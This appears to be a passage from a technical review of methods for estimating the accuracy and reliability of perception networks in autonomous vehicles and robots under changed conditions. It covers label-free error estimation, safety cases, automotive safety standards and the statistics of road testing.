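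The F1 score fell by 0.19 from residential to urban streets, and LanePerf's average error on urban clips was 0.119, more than half that drop. An error that large gives little support for a safety claim. Errors on single clips may partly cancel over a whole city, but Wu and colleagues report only their size, not their direction. The method is more convincing as a way to rank clips. Its predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual ones, where 1 would be perfect, so engineers could use the method to decide which recordings to label first.

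### Radar detectors in rough seas

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence methods on a network that detects ships and buoys in radar echoes. Waves also produce echoes, called clutter, which change with the weather. A radar in Yantai, China, made 71 recordings of about a minute each over three days, in seas ranging from fairly calm to rough. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and predicted each one's error rate on the other 70.

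They averaged the prediction errors within bands of similar true error rates and weighted the bands equally, so that the many easy recordings would not hide bad predictions on the few hard ones. With two classes, target and clutter, average confidence was off by an average of 32 points, difference of confidences by 31 and thresholded confidence by 27. All three methods predicted far too few errors on the recordings where the detector did worst, which is where an operator most needs a warning.

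Average confidence can underestimate error because it compares the network's outputs with the network's own answers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 radar echoes come from targets, the same share as in training, but rough seas lead the detector to label 900 echoes clutter and 100 target, each with 95% confidence. Average confidence predicts an error rate of 5%. But the detector must have missed at least 400 of the 500 targets, so its error rate is at least 40%. Zang and colleagues prove that no other set of labels could give a lower error estimate than the network's own answers.

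Their alternative compares the outputs with the mix of labels seen in training. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here it amounts to assigning 500 "target" labels and 500 "clutter" labels to the 1,000 outputs so that they fit as well as possible. With two classes, the cost of a label is 1 minus the probability the network gave it. The cheapest assignment gives 600 outputs the label the network preferred, at a cost of 0.05 each, and 400 the opposite label, at 0.95 each:

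predicted error = (600 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 41%

On the real recordings, this estimate was off by 3.8 points. A second version, which sets a threshold on the costs in the same way as thresholded confidence, was off by 2.2 points. With five classes, the errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 31 to 38 for the confidence methods.

Much of this improvement depends on targets being as common in use as in training. That assumption is reasonable for a radar watching the same buoys for three days, but the number of pedestrians on a street changes by the hour. If only 100 of the 1,000 echoes came from targets, the method would predict an error rate of 41% even if the detector classified nearly all the echoes correctly. The method can also underestimate errors, which is dangerous. If 900 echoes came from targets and the detector still reported 500, as in training, it would miss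 at least 400 targets while the method predicted few errors.

The method also can't detect mistakes that cancel out. In the example with 500 targets, if all 100 reported targets were false alarms, the detector would have missed all 500 real ones and the error rate would be 60%. The outputs would be the same, so the prediction would still be 41%. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that errors which preserve the overall class proportions may go unnoticed. They prove that, if the class proportions stay the same, their estimate is at least half the gap between the reported and true proportions. The estimate therefore can't be near zero when the gap is large, but the proof puts no upper limit on the true error rate.

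### Why a safety claim needs a bound

All the methods so far give a point estimate, a single best guess. A safety claim such as "this detector is at least 90% accurate in Seattle" needs a lower bound, a figure that the true accuracy will very rarely fall below. Even an unbiased point estimate would be too high about half the time.

The estimates described here are too high much more often than that. Mishra and Liu, whose bound relies on a critic trained to disagree with the network, compared several methods on a wide range of image datasets and one text dataset. The table shows their results for networks that were not trained to hide the differences between domains. "Safe" means the true accuracy was at least as high as predicted.

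| Method | Average error (points) | Share of predictions that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% |
| Original disagreement bound, from raw scores | 15.3 | 99% |
| Overlap-aware method, from raw scores | 11.9 | 93% |
| Original disagreement bound, from embeddings | 28.4 | 100% |
| Overlap-aware method, from embeddings | 25.4 | 99% |

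Thresholded confidence is the most accurate method in the table, but it overestimated the network's accuracy in seven cases out of ten. Subtracting a fixed safety margin doesn't fully solve this. Rosenfeld and Garg chose such margins using all but one of the collections, then tested them on the one left out. The margins gave somewhat less protection than intended, and the adjusted predictions were less accurate than the disagreement bound.

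### What the disagreement bounds assume

The original bound by Rosenfeld and Garg starts from a simple identity. A network's error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so

error on new images = error on test images + (disagreement with the truth on new images − disagreement with the truth on test images)

The true labels of the new images are unknown, so the method uses the critic's answers instead. If the bracketed difference is at least as large with the critic's answers as it would be with the true labels, the result is an upper bound on the error, apart from the sampling allowance.

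Rosenfeld and Garg argue that a network will seldom do worse against the true labels than against the critic, because nobody chose the true labels to make the network fail. If someone had, accuracy in new domains would be 0%. As evidence, they cite their bound's record across many shifts. But they point out that this assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from the sampling allowance. An assessor can't confirm it for a new city without labels from that city, although how the critic's training proceeds gives some indication of whether the bound will hold.

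The bound can also fail for a network that is confidently wrong. The critic's input is the network's embeddings or raw scores, so it must give the same answer for any two images where these are identical. If an image of a pedestrian in fog has the same embedding as a test image of an empty road, a critic that matches the network's prediction on the empty road must also match its wrong prediction that there is no pedestrian, and the bound does not account for that error.

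Such overlaps are more likely after training that hides the difference between two domains, as with the skin-lesion classifiers Tran studied. According to both papers, the original bound was safe in only 75% of cases when it used raw scores from networks trained this way.

Using embeddings instead of raw scores makes the bound more cautious, because embeddings contain more information and so give the critic more ways to disagree. The original bound, which used embeddings, never overstated accuracy but understated it by 28 points on average. For a detector that is 90% accurate, such a bound would support a claim of only about 62%.

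The original critic also gave more pessimistic estimates than necessary because it had to agree with the network on the test images and disagree on very similar new ones. Mishra and Liu's overlap-aware method removes this conflict. It cut the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the improvement depends on assuming that familiar-looking new images are no harder than the test images they resemble.

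That assumption makes the overlap-aware bound less reliable. Both bounds were set to fail at most 1% of the time. The original bound met this target to within rounding when it used raw scores, but the overlap-aware bound failed in 6.6% of cases. When it failed, it overestimated accuracy by 3 points on average, much less than the confidence methods did. Mishra and Liu suspect that it sometimes overestimates how similar the two domains are. For a safety claim, the original bound is the better choice unless the developers can show that familiar-looking images are as easy in the new city as in the old one.

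Neither bound can show that failures are rare, because the sampling allowance is too large. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so reducing it from 2.7 points to 0.1 would take about 7.5 million images from each domain instead of 10,000. If the network had no failures on 3,000 randomly chosen, labelled images from the new city, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate of at most 0.1%, without any assumption about how that city differs from the old one.

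## Underwater and ground vehicles: from reliability estimates to a safety argument

Labels are expensive, but one label can serve for many tests. If a photograph shows a pedestrian, so does a copy in which every pixel is slightly lighter or darker, so developers can run thousands of such copies through a network without paying anyone to label them. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to estimate a network's probability of misclassification per input, the chance that it gives the wrong answer for one input drawn at random from the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method for images and uses the result in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe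 for a stated use.

### Estimating the error rate cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a puzzle from the railway company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and a network has to sort them into two classes. If the points stood for traffic lights, the dangerous error would be to call a red light green. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label.
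2. Estimate how often an input in use will fall in each cell.
3. Draw random points from each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, and add up the results.

O'Brien and colleagues calculated ML Dependability with the same sum, but used success rates instead of error rates. They needed a simulator to check whether each run had succeeded, whereas here the label of one known point in a cell determines what counts as an error throughout that cell.

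This works only if the cells are small enough. Zhao and colleagues calculated from the closest points with different labels that a label should hold over a distance of 0.004013, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 62,500 of them. They estimated each cell's frequency using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every collected data point and adds up the bumps. The estimate is the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area.

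Both estimates are uncertain, and the method carries the uncertainty through to the result. For a cell with frequency f and error rate e, the variance of the product is

e² × Var(f) + f² × Var(e) + Var(e) × Var(f)

Suppose a cell receives 2% of inputs, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and the network misclassifies 10% of the inputs in it, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The cell then adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. The uncertain frequency gives this contribution a standard error of 0.04 percentage points and the uncertain error rate gives it 0.06, which combine to about 0.07. Adding the variances of all the cells' contributions gives the variance of the total, and the total plus 1.96 standard errors is an upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

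For the Siemens puzzle, the estimate was 0.4891% and the upper bound was 0.4899%. This margin is probably too narrow, because the published figures fit the formula only if the value listed as the variance is really the standard error. If it is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%.

Adding up the variances also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The bumps in their density estimate were 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so if the estimated frequency of one cell is too low, its neighbours' are probably too low as well. With 100 equally important cells, the total's standard error is 10 times that of one cell if the errors are independent, but 100 times that of one cell if they are perfectly correlated.

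### True labels where there are no data

On ordinary test points, the network's error rate was 1.8%, almost four times the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues made two more puzzles of the same kind, one with sparse data and one with dense data. The test error was 8.0% for the sparse puzzle, compared with an estimate of 0.83%, and 0.79% for the dense puzzle, compared with an estimate of 0.52%. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error and the estimate are measures of the same quantity, so they should agree. Chance can't explain the gap for the sparse puzzle, even if its test set had only 100 points.

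Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But the way they label the cells may also contribute. If the data points in a cell share a label, the cell gets that label. If their labels conflict, every input in the cell is counted as an error, as a precaution. An empty cell gets the answer the network itself gives most often for random points in it.

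If the network is wrong about nearly every point in an empty cell, the method treats the wrong answer as the truth and records almost no errors there. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network beats random guessing in every cell. They call this a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label the places where it may fail. The gap between test error and the method's estimate was largest for the sparse puzzle and smallest for the dense one, as expected if empty cells caused it.

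The method represents untested conditions as empty cells. If a pedestrian detector had never encountered fog and reported an empty road in nearly every foggy picture of a pedestrian, the method would give it an almost perfect score in those cells.

### Images with thousands of dimensions

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would divide the set of possible images into 2^3,072 cells, a number with 925 digits. Nobody could test them all, and very few would contain anything that looks like a photograph.

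To estimate frequencies, both papers compress the images with a variational auto-encoder, a pair of networks that reduces an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They fit the density to these numbers, using 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The estimated profile therefore depends on what the compression keeps. The rebuilt versions of Dong and colleagues' underwater images preserved the objects but blurred the background, so a change in the background might leave the estimated profile unchanged even if it affected the detector.

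Compression doesn't reduce the number of cells to test, because the network still receives whole images. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing only the most frequent cells, until they cover perhaps 99% of the profile, and assuming that the network fails in the others. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is cautious, but at 99% coverage it can never fall below 1%. They tested 170,000 cells for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs, which at the reported speeds takes about 20 and 43 hours of computing, respectively.

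Dong and colleagues replaced the cells with balls. Each ball contains every image that differs from one known image by no more than a fixed amount in any pixel, so the ball's label is known. They test a random sample of balls and average the error rates, giving more weight to balls whose images should occur more often in use. Conditions without any data used to appear as empty cells, but now they drop out of the estimate altogether. They acknowledge that choosing balls this way can introduce a bias.

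Errors inside a ball can be extremely rare. Around one handwritten digit, the estimated error rate was about 6 in 10 million million million, far too low to measure with random trials. The estimate instead came from a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the method can estimate a chance of one in a billion as nine steps, each with a chance of about one in ten.

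The table compares the two versions of the method with the ordinary test error. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network.

| Images and training | Test error | Zhao and colleagues' estimate | Dong and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
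| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

For the ordinary digit network, the two estimates differ by a factor of 77, although both papers report the same training and test errors. The newer estimate is a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues infer that the digits' estimated frequencies are very uneven, so a minority of images may largely determine the result. Their variance formula does not account for this. If 100 of 10,000 balls carry 90% of the weight, the sample is only as informative as about 120 equally weighted balls, but the formula still divides by 9,999, which would make the calculated standard error about nine times too small.

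On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave about half the test error of adversarial training but three times the estimated probability of misclassification, so a developer who chose by the estimate instead of test error would pick the adversarially trained network. Which network is better depends on whether the changes inside a ball occur in use. Each pixel value could move by up to a tenth of its full range, and the method treats all such changes as equally likely. These resemble heavy random grain more than rain or a low sun, which change many pixels together. Dong and colleagues say that, ideally, the distribution inside a ball should follow natural variations such as lighting.

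They also checked the method on a decision tree that helps doctors judge the risk Covid-19 poses to cancer patients. Its estimate agreed with one from 100,000 direct random samples. This agreement supports the calculation, but not the assumption about which changes occur in use.

### An underwater robot and a ground robot

The underwater study used a simulated BlueROV2, a small robot with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and sonar. The robot had to follow a route through a water tank, inspect objects without getting too close, and dock in a cage. It used a YOLOv3 detector to look for six kinds of object, including pipes, gas canisters and the cage. The researchers collected the training images in a larger simulated pool to keep the detector from learning features specific to the tank.

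The researchers compressed each image from almost 200,000 numbers to 8. They removed images that showed more than one kind of object, because each ball needs a single label, so the estimate leaves out scenes where a pipe partly hides a canister. Adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification, but the detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images.

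The ground study used a real wheeled robot, a Jackal, which had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. This time the estimates suggested that adversarial training could make the detector less reliable. Dong and colleagues conclude that extra robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy too much.

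The two vehicle examples show that the calculation can be done for a working detector, but they are weak evidence that its predictions are correct. The researchers compared training methods and plotted how the estimates settled as they sampled more balls. They did not compare either estimate with the misclassification rate on later missions. O'Brien and colleagues did run that kind of check for their simulated arm.

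### From a system target to an allowed error rate

An operator needs to know whether the robot will hit a pipeline, and an error rate alone is of little help. Dong and colleagues use standard safety engineering tools to connect the error rate to the risk of a collision. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the connections between parts of the system and asks what happens if a signal is late, wrong or missing. For example, if the object detector passes a wrong label to the navigation software, the robot may steer erratically, come too close to an asset or hit it. The team also lists possible remedies, such as acoustic guidance or keeping a greater distance when the detector is uncertain.

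The engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to one unwanted event. Here, the event is the robot getting too close to an asset. They can use the tree to calculate the chance of the event from the failure rates of the parts, or to work backwards from an acceptable chance to the failure rate allowed for each part.

Dong and colleagues give no figures for the tree, but a made-up case shows how it works. Suppose the operator accepts one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions. Thruster faults cause 0.4 of these, which leaves 0.6 for misclassified assets. The sonar catches 99 of every 100 misclassifications, so the detector may misclassify an asset in

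0.0006 / 0.01 = 6% of missions

If a mission involves 200 assets, the allowed error rate is about 0.03% per asset. The upper bound on the probability of misclassification would have to be below that.

The result depends heavily on the sonar failing independently of the camera. If bubble clouds disturb both, and the sonar misses half of the detector's errors, misclassifications will cause a loss of safe distance in 3% of missions. That is 50 times the share allotted to them, even though the detector still meets its target.

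Someone also has to choose the target at the top of the tree. Regulators use several principles, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable or requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Dong and colleagues favour comparing the underwater robot with human divers and remote operators, but they could not derive a numerical target because statistics on human performance are lacking. They urge the industry to collect them.

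### What the argument claims and where to challenge it

The safety case starts from the claim that the robot is acceptably safe. That is too vague to test, so the argument replaces it with the claim that the robot meets all its safety requirements. This step needs justification, because the robot could meet every requirement and still be unsafe if the team overlooked a hazard. The fault tree then breaks the requirements down into claims about individual parts. For the detector's classifications, the final claim is that, with a stated confidence, the probability of misclassifying an input is below the required limit.

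The evidence for that claim is the estimate from the cells or balls. Each assumption behind the estimate appears in the template as a claim that developers must justify for their own application, so an assessor can see exactly what to question.

An assessor should first check the claim that the collected images represent the operational profile. Developers usually balance training images so that a network learns rare objects as well as common ones, which makes the frequencies differ from those in operation. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the images, generating new ones or using records from similar products, and note that none of these images need labels for this purpose. Developers can also update the profile and the safety case while the system is in use, but this corrects the estimate only after the robot or car is already working in the changed conditions.

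For the pedestrian detector, images from Palo Alto would give the probability of misclassification in Palo Alto. Developers could use unlabelled images from Seattle to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell there, but labels and error rates would still be available only for inputs near the Palo Alto images. Where Seattle images fall in cells without labels, the developers would have to accept the network's majority answer as correct, assume failure or pay for labels.

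The template also covers less than its top claim suggests. A detector has to classify an object, locate it, detect it in time and keep track of it, but Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for classification. They count only the first image in which an object appears. This sensibly avoids treating 30 nearly identical frames as 30 tests, but it also leaves out any error made a second later, when the robot is closer.

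### Safety integrity levels

Many safety standards group systems by how reliable they have to be. The general standard IEC 61508 calls these groups safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists failure rates for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, ranging from 1 in 10 uses at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 uses at level 4. Equipment that works continuously has a limit on failures per hour instead.

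Cars have their own levels, from A to D, in the standard ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often people are exposed to the situation (1 to 4) and for how hard it is to control (1 to 3), then add the three numbers. A total of 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, and lower totals have no level. Failing to brake for a pedestrian could score 10 in a driverless city car, because the injury may be fatal, pedestrians are common and there is no driver to brake instead. If an attentive driver could easily prevent the accident, the total would fall to 8. Limiting the car to certain roads or weather can also lower the total by reducing exposure.

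Lohn gives approximate hourly failure rates of one in a million for level A, one in 10 million for levels B and C, and one in 100 million for level D. In ISO 26262, such numerical targets concern random hardware faults, such as a broken sensor. For software, the level determines how rigorously developers must specify, check and test it. Lohn also quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for hardware. A failure rate for a neural network therefore has no obvious place in the older standards.

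A system can reach a higher level than its parts. For example, two sufficiently independent level B parts can together meet level D. As with the robot's camera and sonar, the developers have to show that the parts don't fail for the same reason.

### What the four standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. The second edition, from 2018, is still current, and ISO confirmed its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024. A third edition is in preparation, and a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* went to a twelve-week ballot in October 2026. The draft's scope excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so a pedestrian detector that runs exactly as built but misses someone has not malfunctioned in this sense.

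ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance. This is the first edition, and the second had reached the working draft stage by July 2026. Developers set an acceptable level of risk, for instance by comparison with accident statistics, and turn it into pass-or-fail test targets. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the tests should show that the system meets its risk criterion in the scenarios it can reasonably be expected to encounter during its lifetime. Good results in Palo Alto are therefore not enough for a system that can be expected to drive in Seattle in November.

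ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to machine learning. It includes guidance on data, testing, field monitoring and the respective roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. ISO marked this first edition for revision in February 2026. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers derive the network's requirements from sources that include the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs and weaknesses found in operation.

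*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the network. According to the paper, no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. Dong and colleagues' fault tree is one way to do the conversion, but they lack a top-level target, which shows how hard the conversion is to complete.

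UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), is organised around the safety case. Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that it offers a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims. Pavlitska (2026) reports in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 address a network's ability to generalise beyond its training data, while ISO 26262 does not.

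None of the four standards provides a way to gain approval based only on a predicted failure rate for untested conditions. A developer can include such a prediction in a safety case under ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600, but has to defend the assumptions behind it and support it with other evidence, such as tests in the new conditions, hazard analysis and monitoring in use. The prediction is most useful for deciding where to test first and for limiting where the car may drive in the meantime.

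### How far perception networks are from these rates

Suppose a driverless car has to detect 20 pedestrians an hour, and each miss would cause an accident. To stay within a limit of one failure in 100 million hours, it can miss only one pedestrian in 2 billion. The Berkeley-trained detector that Gannamaneni and colleagues studied in 2025 missed about 6% of pedestrians, even with the smallest ones excluded, which is about 120 million times the allowed rate. The detector is an older design, but a network with a hundredth of its errors would still exceed that rate by a factor of more than a million.

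The comparison exaggerates the danger, because a car has many chances to detect the same person. If each frame had an independent 6% chance of a miss, eight frames would be enough to meet the limit. But successive frames from one camera are far from independent. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is invisible to the detector in every frame, perhaps because of a dark coat on an unlit road, more frames from that camera will never bring the miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Another kind of sensor, such as lidar or radar, can help if it detects the people the camera misses.

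Prediction errors are also too large, as they were for the robot arm with its Safety Function, since an error of 2 percentage points is 40 million times the allowed miss rate in this example. Salako and Muhammad use an even stricter illustrative target for a safety monitor, about one error in 9 billion classifications, and stress that they did not derive it from level D. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take more than 27 billion independent classifications without a failure, or 87 years of continuous operation at ten classifications a second.

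## Road tests: what miles, scenarios and failure logs can show

Road testers count the crashes, injuries and deaths that involve the whole car, so they don't have to estimate its accidents from one network's error rate, which is hard to do. But deaths are very rare per mile, even with human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

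The calculation is the 3/n bound with miles in place of tests. If F is the human death rate per mile, 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher requires this many miles without a death:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. A fleet of thousands, such as Waymo's, can cover that distance much faster, but a company with that many cars on the road has already released them.

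The distance depends on what the testers count and what they want to show:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a single one, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20% safer and have an 80% chance of proving it. Crashes happen often enough to measure their rate, but a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate. A car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still, very occasionally, fail at high speed.

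The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. A software update or a change of season breaks the first assumption. The figure for human drivers covers all American roads, weather and vehicles, including motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock point out that cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions need a different human benchmark.

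### A 1993 argument about very reliable software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had described the same limit for software in general. One of their examples was the requirement that an airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and a tester who knows nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

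t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. A tester who wants an even chance of another billion hours without a failure must first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

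Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much a good track record adds. If a team's method has produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. They concluded that nobody could validate such extreme reliability for complex software, even by combining tests with other evidence. They also warned that a reliability figure holds only for a particular environment, and that no one knew how to convert it to another. O'Brien's group and others have since tried to do this for neural networks, but for far higher failure rates.

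### Adding what the developers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything the developers know before testing begins, but Bayesian inference can include it. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities, together called the prior, using the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, however, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

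Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only part of a prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design target". Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the claim the least support. Researchers first applied the method to systems such as nuclear reactor protection, where any failure is serious and none has occurred in testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars, including cars with a few failures on record.

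The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a vehicle that works on a farm, with the less demanding failure rates that Zhao and colleagues use for restricted environments:

1. The developers are 90% confident that the vehicle meets its target of at most one failure in 10,000 miles. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one in 1,000.
2. The assessor puts the whole 90% at exactly one failure in 10,000 miles. Any better vehicle would be more likely to produce a clean record, which would help the claim.
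3. The assessor puts the other 10% just above one failure in 1,000 miles. A vehicle like that violates the claim but has the best chance of passing the test anyway.
4. The vehicle drives 830 miles without a failure. The chance of this is 92.0% for the good vehicle and 43.6% for the bad one.
5. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 for the good vehicle and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044 for the bad one. The probability that the claim is true is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%.

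The 3/n rule would require 3,000 miles. The difference comes from the prior, because the test only improved the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. With a prior confidence of 10% instead of 90%, the vehicle would need about 5,700 miles.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues assume a target 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who is only 10% confident before testing needs 476 million. The conservative method requires the same 275 million miles as Kalra and Paddock's calculation when the assessor's prior confidence is about one half.

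No amount of driving can justify a claim stricter than the target, because the developers have given no reason to believe in anything better.

### Who has to justify the prior

The 90% takes the place of 206 million miles of driving, so an assessor should examine it at least as carefully as the test record. Without it, 69 million miles without a death is weak evidence, because cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of achieving the same record.

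Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on simulation, on the history of similar systems and above all on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. A subsystem that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can be simple enough for engineers to verify with conventional methods. Salako and Muhammad also suggest structured interviews with experts, and recommend checking how much the result changes if the experts' figure is wrong.

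A company's record with earlier products is unlikely to provide 90% confidence by itself. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the company would need eight comparable products that had all met the target. The target is about one death in 9 billion miles, and confirming it for one product by the 3/n rule would take more than 27 billion miles without a death. The confidence would have to come mostly from the verified safety subsystem, which works only if the subsystem can prevent the accidents that matter. For example, an emergency stop that relies on the pedestrian detector will not stop the car for someone the detector has missed.

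Deaths on the road also raise the required mileage much more under the conservative method. To claim a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the car needs about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's method and 79 billion by the conservative one, even with 90% prior confidence. The least favourable prior also changes once people have died. It now assigns the 90% to an almost perfect car, with one death in a million billion miles. Such a car is very unlikely to have caused 43 deaths, so the prior confidence gives the claim the least support.

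### Taking a clean record to another city

The conservative method can also handle a move from one city to another. The assessor must also state how probable it is that the car is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one. Zhao and colleagues start with a car that has driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death, just enough to support the safety claim there. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in the new city, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million miles without a death in the new city, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

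The last figure is more than twice what the first city required. To do better by setting aside the first city's results and starting again, the developers would need a new reason to be 90% confident that the car meets its target in the second city, because their original 90% confidence was about the first.

At 80% confidence, more failure-free miles in the first city at first reduce the distance required in the second city. Eventually they increase it, because an extremely long failure-free record starts to suggest that the first city was unusually easy. Salako and Muhammad found a similar effect when they allowed for doubt about whether tests are independent. As the failure-free record grew, the conservative confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because even an unsafe system can go a long time without failing if easy conditions persist.

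For a car with 90% prior confidence, the second belief must also exceed 10%. Otherwise the method gives no confidence in the claim for the new city, however far the car drives in either place. A developer moving from Palo Alto to Seattle in November could hardly be 99% sure that the darker, wetter city is no more dangerous. Knowing how often it rains there would help set the figure, but someone would still have to justify it.

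### From miles to scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so developers prefer to test cars in scenarios they expect to be difficult, usually in simulation or on a closed track. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that this practice has no agreed rule for when to stop and gives no figure for the risk that remains. Even if a car passes in every scenario they test, developers still won't know how often it will crash.

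They propose to measure the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that the car fails in one scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

probability of failure per scenario = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is one fully specified scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles per hour on a wet road at dusk. I(x) is 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. Op(x) is the scenario's relative frequency in the operational profile, and the integral runs over the operational design domain. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

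In practice, developers group the scenarios into types, such as "pedestrian steps out from between parked cars". The integral then becomes the weighted sum that O'Brien and colleagues used for the robot arm.

Ordinary driving samples scenarios at the frequencies in the operational profile, so testers can estimate the failure rate by counting failures. Testers who choose their scenarios have to supply those frequencies themselves. If a search program picked the hardest cases within a type of scenario, they have to correct for that too. But they can reweight their results for Seattle, as long as the failure rate within each type stays the same there. Testers who have only total miles and crashes can't do this unless the logs also record what kind of situation the car was in.

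### Why neither kind of test always finds more

It seems obvious that testing difficult scenarios must improve a car faster than waiting for them to occur. Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the fault is. In their simplest model, the car has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of all scenarios in use. If a test reveals the fault, the developers repair it completely and introduce no new one. After t randomly drawn scenarios, the expected failure rate is

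q × (1 − q)ᵗ

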